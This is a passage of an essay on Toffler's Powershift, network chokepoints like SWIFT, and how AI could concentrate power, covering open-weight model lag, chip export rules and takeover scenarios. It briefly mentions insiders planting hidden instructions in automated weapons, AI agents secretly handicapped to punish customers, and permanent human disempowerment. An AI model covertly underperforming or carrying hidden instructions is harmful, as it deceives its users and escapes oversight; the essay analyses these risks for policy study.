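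Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, add that the shape of a network can concentrate power. Many networks grow unevenly, and a few hubs end up with far more connections than any other member. For example, linking each of 1,000 banks directly to every other bank would take 499,500 lines, while linking them all to a central hub would take 1,000. A new bank will naturally join the hub that most other banks already use, which makes that hub more useful to the next one.

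A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which *Weaponized interdependence* calls the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. States have used SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. It could demand them because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Farrell and Newman note that a state needs suitable domestic institutions as well as legal authority over the hub.

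The United States could put pressure on Europeans even without controlling SWIFT. When President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, many of the penalties he restored applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, as Farrell and Newman point out. The French oil company Total, which had said that American banks were involved in more than 90% of its financing, gave up a large gas project in Iran. European governments set up their own payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

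Toffler was right that people who control information can gain power over those who need it, but networks weaken only some hierarchies. The people who lose power are usually those who held it because of their position in the old system, such as soap salesmen and middle managers. Much of that power can go to whoever runs the new system, which may be a bigger and more distant hierarchy than the old one.

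Cutting people off from a hub gives its owner power over them only if they have no good alternative. In March 2022 the European Union barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of the reserves of Russia's central bank. The International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, largely because Russia still had oil and gas to sell and many buyers found other ways to pay.

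## Concentrated power and the case of AI

Russia's oil gave it a way around SWIFT. Whoever controls a hub has power over people who have no way around it. The last ten assumptions in *Powershift*'s appendix give Toffler's view of how much of this power is tolerable.

### Inequality that moves and inequality that freezes

Toffler neither expected nor wanted power to be equal. In Wirearchy's transcription, he argues that chance would immediately upset an equal distribution, and that attempts to correct old inequalities create new ones (16). The officials who run a land reform, for example, gain power over both landlords and tenants. He also argues that an inequality at one level can balance an inequality at another (17). Today, for example, the United States has better AI chips than China, but China refines most of the rare earths that American factories need, so each can hurt the other. Toffler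 considers perfect balance at every level almost impossible (18), and says only a society that had stopped changing could keep it (19). He thought it immoral to stop change while millions of people starve.

Toffler condemns a system that "freezes the maldistribution" of the resources that give power, and he thinks it doubly immoral to do so by race, gender or another inborn trait. By this test, the permanence of an inequality matters more than its size. Toffler would have little objection if one family owned half the land in a town but a different family held that position in each generation. He would object much more if the richest family owned only a third but the law forbade anyone else to buy it.

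Toffler's argument works only against perfect equality. A government can tax large fortunes every year without stopping change. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, he ends up $250,000 richer and the equal distribution is gone. Nozick objected that restoring it would mean constantly interfering with people's free choices. Toffler objected on more practical grounds that whoever interferes gains power too, which is a reason to monitor the tax collectors rather than abolish the tax.

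### Surplus order

Toffler argues that overconcentration of power produces a Stalin or a Hitler (21). He considers underconcentration equally dangerous and gives the example of Lebanon, where scores of groups were fighting for power without any agreed idea of law (22). Lebanon's civil war ended in October 1990, the month *Powershift* came out, when Syrian troops drove General Michel Aoun from the presidential palace. With too little power of its own, Lebanon remained under Syrian domination until the troops left in 2005.

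Toffler separates "socially necessary order" from "surplus order" to judge how much state power is too much (23). A regime should have just enough power to provide some safety from "real (not imagined)" external threats, plus a little internal order and civility (24). Anything more is surplus, and people have moral grounds to oppose or even overthrow a state that imposes it (25). The idea resembles "surplus repression" in *Eros and Civilization* (1955), where the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse distinguished the restraint that any civilization needs from the extra restraint that keeps a particular group dominant.

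The word "real" makes this standard hard to apply. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Voters could not inspect the secret intelligence, and the weapons turned out not to exist. Under Toffler's theory this should be the normal case, since a government that controls the information about threats can influence how much power people think it needs. Leaving the decision to each citizen is no better. Timothy McVeigh believed the US government had become a tyranny, and he killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The standard needs courts, legislators or journalists who can see the evidence and contradict the government, but Toffler mentions none of them in his assumptions.

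Assumptions 19 and 24 can also conflict. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a white high school. There was no external threat, and the city would have been quieter if he had left the school segregated. But segregation froze an unequal distribution of power based on race, which Toffler calls doubly immoral. Toffler could stretch "civility" to cover the paratroopers, but so broad a definition would not limit the state much.

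### From states to companies

Toffler wrote assumptions 24 and 25 about regimes and states. On a strict reading, nothing could justify a company's power over people, because a company does not defend a country's borders. On a looser reading, the assumptions don't apply to companies at all, because customers can go elsewhere. The looser reading suits a bakery but not a company whose customers have no alternative. Toffler also warns in assumption 21 against overconcentrated "power resources", and he does not say that a state must hold them.

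The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how an AI company could reach that position. He presents this as an unlikely worst case, and he builds on Adam Smith and recent political economy rather than on *Powershift*, so the comparison with Toffler is an interpretation. His scenario assumes that the best AI remains expensive to develop. In it, governments desperate for growth and afraid of China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. Government backing then lets these companies borrow more cheaply than others and buy their suppliers and customers, until much of the economy is part of what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

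Part of the mechanism is what economists call the hold-up problem. For example, a firm might replace accountants who cost $10 million a year with an AI service that costs $2 million. Once the accountants have left, the supplier can raise its price to nearly $10 million before it makes sense for the firm to rebuild the department, and rehiring costs may let the supplier charge even more. If a rival offers an equally good service for $3 million, the supplier can't charge much more than that. As with SWIFT, the supplier's power depends on how good the alternatives are.

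Carvalho also expects AI companies to be able to punish firms and countries. They could deny a disfavored firm access to their models, or stage the equivalent of a national strike in a country that relied on AI for its labor. This is the chokepoint effect again, applied to labor instead of payments. A victim might be unable to prove it was being punished, because a secretly handicapped AI agent looks much like one that is merely bad at the job.

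In Carvalho's scenario, the leading companies eventually merge with the security services, because their models could help design weapons. Toffler's rule for states would then apply to them, but they would also have the one excuse he accepts, protection from an external threat. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy that aims to limit economic control as well as protect consumers. This policy requires a government strong enough to confront the companies, and a state with only the minimum power that assumption 24 allows might be too weak.

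### Power without people

Toffler saw knowledge as something people hold, so he expected workers who were hard to replace to gain power. Anyone who wanted their knowledge would have to hire, persuade or at least tolerate them. AI could do the work without them, and this possibility is the biggest difference between his theory and the recent literature.

Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries largely because they feared riots and strikes. They also paid for schools and hospitals because they needed capable workers. If AI and robots can do the work, and AI can help suppress dissent, both reasons weaken. This part of his argument, unlike the black hole, doesn't require a monopoly. Even if a thousand competing AI companies sold cheap labor to the owners of capital, the owners could still need everyone else less.

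*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the same reasoning to force. Even a dictator depends on supporters who can abandon him, and even the engineer who designs a bomb's guidance system can resign. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Drones and robots built to obey would carry out such an order.

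An automated army might also make coups easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that an insider could plant hidden instructions, or an attacker could seize control of the weapons through a cyberattack. A coup would then depend on the few people who can give or alter commands rather than on thousands of soldiers. Toffler would have recognized that ability as a form of knowledge, though of the least democratic kind, like a trader's secret.

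If supporters cannot defect, power may also stop changing hands. Toffler assumed that chance would keep disturbing any distribution of power, which made equality impossible but also meant that no dictator was safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged. Toffler condemned freezing the distribution of power, but he wrote when no ruler had a reliable way to do it.

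They also explain how a small economic lead could grow. In ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one period ahead on the same path stays ahead by the same ratio. They consider an economy of size e^(t²) at time t, whose growth rate keeps rising. A country one period ahead on that path is e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 3 times at the start, 20 times after one period and 150 times after two. This is a toy example, and no real economy has kept to such a path for long, but it shows that a country's relative lead can grow even when both countries follow the same growth rule.

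People are not dispensable yet. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Their engineers are about as hard to replace as any worker Toffler had in mind. Oil states are a rough historical comparison, because their rulers can live on oil money instead of their subjects' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Rulers who need people less can ignore them more easily, but institutions that already work can prevent this.

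*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It claims only that these systems make consequential decisions and coordinate activity on a large scale, not that they are conscious. It distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Judging by their names, economic and physical power correspond to Toffler's wealth and violence, while epistemic and narrative power divide his overly broad category of "knowledge" into what people know and the stories they believe. Authoritative power has no clear place in his triad, the same gap that Boulding's idea of legitimacy exposed.

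Toffler defined power as an aspect of relationships among people, so for him an AI system could only be somebody's tool. That view is still the safer starting point. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank chose the software and can replace it, and describing the software as the actor makes it easier for the bank to avoid blame. The newer scheme becomes more useful as owners lose the ability to understand or overrule their systems' decisions.

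### Models spread faster than chips

Whether AI gives a few owners this much power depends on how quickly everyone else can get comparable AI. The best evidence for Toffler's optimism is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

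Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Still, a monopoly that lasts less than a year is weak by historical standards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. This is a very good example of what Toffler meant by democratic knowledge.

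The knowledge of how to make the models spreads less easily. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data, although a Swiss public consortium has released a national model complete with data and code. Without the data and code, someone who downloads a model can use and modify it but can't readily make the next one.

Running a model also takes chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to give the model's weights away. The weights are non-rival, but a chip working for one user is unavailable to others. If eight chips can run 100 AI agents at once, a company with 80,000 chips can run a million. That gives it 10,000 times as much labor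 as a university with eight chips, even though both have the same knowledge.

Compute is far more concentrated than models are. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times that capacity. Two sites are weak evidence of the countries' totals, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Building at this scale is also expensive, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the Inner Mongolian site at $6.4 billion so far.

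The US government has drawn the same distinction between models and chips, choosing to restrict the chips, which are hard to copy. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold for "significant" is low, equal to roughly 760 H100s. The same rule abolished the export category for model weights.

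BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the rule would keep sensitive technology from threatening national security, but its announcement does not describe the threat in detail. The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public had 60 days afterwards to comment. Toffler's standard does not settle whether the rule is surplus order, partly because outsiders can't check the threat and partly because he was thinking of a regime's power over its own people, while this rule mostly restricts foreigners.

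Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the leaders despite having far fewer chips at home, so compute is not the whole advantage. But some of them rented chips abroad, which the new rule is meant to stop. Even a constant lag could become more serious if AI made growth accelerate. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, the leader's economy starts out only 6% larger than that of a country a quarter of a period behind. After two periods, it is almost three times as large.

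### The dangers of spreading AI widely

Many other things would have to happen before a concentrated AI industry led to a permanent loss of freedom. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's future and any realistic way to regain it. They argue that handing decisions to AI is not enough to establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement. Each step needs its own evidence. This requirement also weakens Carvalho's worst case, in which AI companies must dominate the economy, turn that dominance into political power, and then meet no effective resistance from voters, courts or rival states. Toffler's test of freezing likewise concerns the point at which a bad arrangement becomes impossible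 to undo.

Spreading AI as widely as possible has dangers of its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rapid technological progress could lower the skill and money needed to make biological weapons. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If 10,000 employees of AI companies have access to a model that can design one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1%, but if 100 million people have access, about 100 of them would.

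This only partly resembles the Lebanon of assumption 22, whose problem went beyond the number of people with guns. Swiss reservists keep army rifles at home, and Switzerland is peaceful because its people accept a common law and its police can enforce it. A strong government can therefore coexist with widespread means of violence as long as one offender can do only limited damage before the police arrive, which would not be true of an offender with an engineered pathogen.

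Fear of such weapons can concentrate power. Carvalho points out that a government might restrict advanced AI to keep it from terrorists and hostile states, which would protect the leading companies from competition even if their technology were cheap to copy. The restriction could go further than necessary even if the threat were real.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep the best AI available to many parties. Carvalho wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own systems. Both proposals resemble the balance in assumption 17, in which several strong powers check one another without every individual having an equal share of power. Their weakness is that rivals also push one another to move faster. In Carvalho's account, competition with China leads the US government to put speed ahead of safety.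 More competitors might add to that pressure.
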